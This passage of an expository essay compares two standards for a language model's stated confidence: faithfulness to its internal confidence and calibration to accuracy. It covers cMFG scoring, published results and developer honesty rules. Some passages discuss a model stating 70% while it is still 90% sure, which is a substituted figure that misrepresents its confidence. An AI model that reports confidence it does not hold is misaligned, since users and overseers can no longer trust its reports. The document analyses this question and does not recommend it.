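Reasoning with a record most closely resembles what the forecaster does, because the model has the information in front of it and could respond differently to a different record. This method also has the weakest evidence of improvement. Training and outside adjustment have produced much larger gains in calibration, but with either method a model can state an accurate "70%" without ever lowering an initial estimate of 90% itself.

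## Judging a corrected report by internal confidence or by accuracy

A model might report 70% confidence when its raw confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 70%. That report is perfect on **factual calibration**, which compares it with accuracy, but 20 points off on **faithfulness**, which compares it with internal confidence. The faithfulness gap is the same regardless of how the model arrived at 70%.

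### How researchers measure each gap

Researchers usually measure factual calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which requires an answer key. Faithfulness doesn't require one, and researchers can score it for a single response. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into assertions and give each one two scores from 0 to 1:

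- **Decisiveness** is how likely a reader would think the assertion is, going only by the wording. "The bill will pass" scores close to 1, and "There is a 70% chance that the bill will pass" scores about 0.7.
- **Confidence** is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the assertion. The model answers the question 20 more times, and if two of those answers are that the bill will fail, its confidence that the bill will pass is 0.9.

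For a response with *N* assertions, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model answers, "The bill will pass, probably in May." It is 0.9 confident that the bill will pass but sounds certain, a gap of 0.1. It is 0.4 confident that it will pass in May, but a reader takes "probably" to mean 0.7, a gap of 0.3. The average gap is 0.2, so the response's faithfulness is 0.8.

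Another language model judges the wording, which adds some error. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found that decisiveness scores from the 2024 method correlated at only 0.21 with people's ratings of hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own method.

Here are the scores for the running example, with a raw confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Faithfulness |
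| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

No reported number can match both the model's internal confidence and its accuracy, because the first is 90% and the second is 70%. Any figure between them is too low by one standard and too high by the other, and the two errors always add up to 20 points. If the model's internal confidence were also 70%, a report of "70%" would be both faithful and calibrated. The two standards therefore conflict only when internal confidence is miscalibrated, as it often is after preference tuning.

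### Why the cMFG score averages over confidence levels

A model's average faithfulness depends heavily on which questions it gets. Two models that always sound certain can score very differently. If one gets easy questions and has an average internal confidence of 0.9, its average faithfulness is 0.9, while one that gets hard questions and has an average internal confidence of 0.5 scores 0.5.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten levels of internal confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each level, and average the ten results with equal weight. They call this the conditional mean faithful generation score, or **cMFG**. Both imaginary models would get about 0.5.

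The researchers treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, but one that always hedges to the same degree can score higher. If a model conveys a confidence of *d* every time, and its answers are spread evenly within each confidence level, its cMFG is 1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2.

| Confidence conveyed in every answer | cMFG |
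| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.75 |

A model that attached "70%" to every answer would have a cMFG of 0.71, although users could not tell from the number how confident it was in any particular answer. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the model's decisiveness also rises and falls with its confidence.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that some models only have confidence levels between, say, 0.6 and 1. Six of the ten levels would then be empty, and counting those as zero would give even a perfectly faithful model a cMFG of 0.4. The paper's revised score, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence that a model has.

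### Which signal counts as the model's confidence

All of this measures internal confidence by agreement between repeated answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains that a faithful "I am confident" then means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. But a user who asks about the bill wants to know whether it will pass. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it twenty times out of twenty, and by this measure it should sound certain.

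Suppose the same model also has an internal signal of its accuracy, like the ones researchers have read with probes, and the signal is 0.7 for this answer. If that signal counts as the model's confidence, the judgment about whether the report is faithful reverses.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Faithfulness to agreement between answers (0.9) | Faithfulness to the accuracy signal (0.7) |
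| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Defending every corrected report this way would be too easy. Researchers train such probes to predict accuracy, so if they define confidence as whatever the probe finds, testing a report for faithfulness becomes almost the same as testing it for factual calibration. The signal is more plausibly the model's confidence if the model relies on it, for example to decide whether to answer. Miao and Ungar found separate internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence, so even then a stated "70%" might match the signal without depending on it.

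There is also a case for judging the report by the model's confidence before tuning. Yona and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that the base model often best captures a model's knowledge, and that tuning tends to damage this information. If a base model's confidence was 0.7 and tuning raised it to 0.9, a report of "70%" is unfaithful to the tuned model but faithful to the base model. Someone who sees tuning as damage to a gauge would prefer the base model's 0.7. Others might see the tuned model as a different agent, with no more reason to report the base model's confidence than the forecaster has to report a colleague's.

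Gani and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters in practice. They studied seven models, mostly ones that write out long reasoning before answering, on five sets of questions. They scored the wording of each reasoning step against three measures of confidence, based on the model's hidden states (its internal activations), its token probabilities, and how often it produced a consistent step when restarted from the same point. These are the average cMFG* scores of two of the models:

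| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Agreement between restarts | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the first two measures and slightly less faithful by the last. Over whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability measure but only 0.10 with agreement between restarts. The researchers suggest that a model may not have a single uncertainty signal that its words could express.

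None of the three measures directly estimates accuracy, so the study doesn't test the reversal in the running example. The sizes of the gaps also depend partly on arbitrary choices. For instance, the measure based on token probabilities isn't a probability, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1 to fit the scale.

### How faithfully models express their confidence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers asked the models to hedge where appropriate, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. That is slightly below what a model would get by saying "70%" every time. The models often hedged when they were confident and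 sounded certain when they weren't.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any request for hedging, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each model and dataset. Liu and colleagues then told models that they were highly sensitive to their own uncertainty, and gave them examples of hedges. On questions that included many obscure topics, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. The same kind of prompt without the claim about sensitivity reached 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the gain came from the rest of the prompt. A model that sounded 50% confident in every answer would also score 0.75. Still, people chose the responses from the longer prompts over those from a simple request for hedging 83% of the time.

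These prompts made almost no difference to the faithfulness of the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested. Training a model to reason at length also made its wording less faithful. After such training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote in a hesitant, self-questioning style, and its average decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence, measured from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

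A model might still use uncertainty phrases consistently, even if it uses them differently from most people. If it writes "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, anyone who knows this can interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence when using it and checked how well that average predicted its confidence elsewhere.

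The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Models seemed to rank phrases by confidence in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them.

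This test matters for corrected reports because a perfectly consistent correction would pass it. If a model states "70%" whenever its raw confidence is 0.9, and "60%" whenever it is 0.6, someone with the calibration curve can recover the raw number. The report would still lose points for faithfulness. The models' actual hedges are less useful because the confidence behind a phrase varies by subject.

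### Whether better calibration makes reports less faithful

Liu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and factual calibration are different problems, partly because the correlations between cMFG and ECE were mostly weak to moderate. Their ECE compares a model's internal confidence with its accuracy, while cMFG compares the confidence its wording expresses with its internal confidence. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if nobody had corrected its reports, so these correlations don't show that a correction makes reports less faithful.

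They also tested the effect of three calibration methods on four models and four datasets. The starting scores were between 0.51 and 0.62.

- **Temperature scaling** raised cMFG in eight of the sixteen combinations, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three.
- **Fact-and-Reflection**, which has a model state relevant facts and reflect on them first, lowered the scores to between 0.17 and 0.29.
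- **Shifting Attention to Relevance**, which gives less weight to irrelevant words when estimating uncertainty, lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.17.

The large drops for the last two methods may partly come from the score itself. For answers with a single assertion, even a model that always chose the most misleading wording would score at least 0.2 if it had answers at all ten confidence levels. When its confidence is 0.5, for example, the confidence its wording expresses can't differ by more than 0.5. A score of 0.10 therefore suggests that some levels had no answers, which is the flaw that Gani and colleagues later described.

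Liu and Cohan think models may be able to meet both standards. For seven of their 13 models, the confidence behind a given phrase correlated above 0.6 with accuracy on the dataset, so a model that chose its hedges using its sense of a task's difficulty might be both faithful and calibrated. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because it compares whole datasets. It doesn't show that a model can tell when it is overconfident about a particular kind of question, as the model in the running example would need to.

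### The case for each standard

**The case for factual calibration** is that people act on the numbers they hear. Suppose a client faces the forecaster's earlier choice of whether to spend $20,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss if the bill fails. If a model reports 90% confidence that the bill will pass, he keeps his money. But if such bills pass only 70% of the time, he should have bought the protection, and relying on the model's faithful report costs him $10,000 on average. Knowing that the model would have given the same answer again doesn't help him.

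In the 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues object that models often can't tell which of their answers are wrong, so a calibrated model would have to hedge all its answers equally, which would make the hedges useless. This is a good objection to using ECE alone, but the Brier score would reward a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Equal hedges aren't completely useless either, because they would have given the client reason to buy the protection.

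The case for faithfulness rests partly on honesty. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that has become very confident of something false. If calibration requires it to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure," it misrepresents its confidence. That seems right if someone else imposed the hedge. But the model in this example has no evidence that its sources are bad. If it learned that they were and became less confident as a result, the same hedge would be sincere.

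Faithfulness may also be easier to achieve. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that a model can notice that its internal confidence is 0.6 and choose suitable words without knowing whether its answer is true. They call the errors that remain when a model is confident but wrong "honest mistakes", and think that only more knowledge can fix them. The forecaster's example suggests another remedy, since she lowered her confidence by learning how often she had been wrong before, without learning anything new about the bill.

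Their paper uses a simulation to show why hedging is better than staying silent. A well-calibrated model gets 25% of questions wrong, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as researchers typically find (an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing). To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the reported range, it would have to withhold about 28%. Hedging lets users keep those answers. But the simulated model's confidence is already calibrated, so a faithful hedge would also be accurate, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer "90%" to "70%" when the two standards conflict.

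Critics may reply that models already have better information about what is true, and that researchers only need better probes to find it. The authors doubt that one signal of truth could cover every obscure fact, but the running example needs much less. A signal of 0.7 for a group of answers that are right 70% of the time would be enough to correct the model's confidence, even if the signal couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

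A stronger argument for faithful reports is that they can help people check the model. A developer who sees only "70%" can't tell whether tuning has pushed the model's internal confidence up to 90%. But the developer can record the raw number separately, and most users have no calibration curve, so an uncorrected "90%" misleads them.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for something like each standard in the documents they publish about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes from its account of honesty, in which a truthful Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and a calibrated Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence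 and sound reasoning".

The second rule is about the uncertainty that Claude *has*, so an accurate number isn't enough to satisfy it. If we can speak of a model's beliefs at all, whether a corrected report meets both rules depends on what has happened to them:

| The model's state when it says "I am 70% sure" | Truthful | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its confidence has moved from 0.9 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
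| It is still 0.9 confident and has substituted the number | No | The number is, but its uncertainty isn't |
| It has an impression of 0.9 and a considered view of 0.7 | Yes | Yes, in its considered view |

In the middle case, the model could truthfully say that answers like this one are right 70% of the time, if it had a record to support that. It would still not meet the calibration rule until its own confidence changed.

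OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the February 2025 revision, "Do not lie" is a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the lowest level, according to the headings listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger Zvi. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), customization and personalization should never override principles above the guideline level. A personalized style could therefore make a model hedge less, as long as it didn't make the model lie.

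Both "70%" and "90%" express uncertainty, so that heading alone doesn't settle which one a model should state. The rule against lying counts against saying "I am 70% sure" if the model is still 90% sure, but it doesn't stop a developer from correcting the number openly. An app could show "70%, estimated from this model's past accuracy" beside the answer. It would then give users the calibrated figure without presenting it as the model's own confidence.
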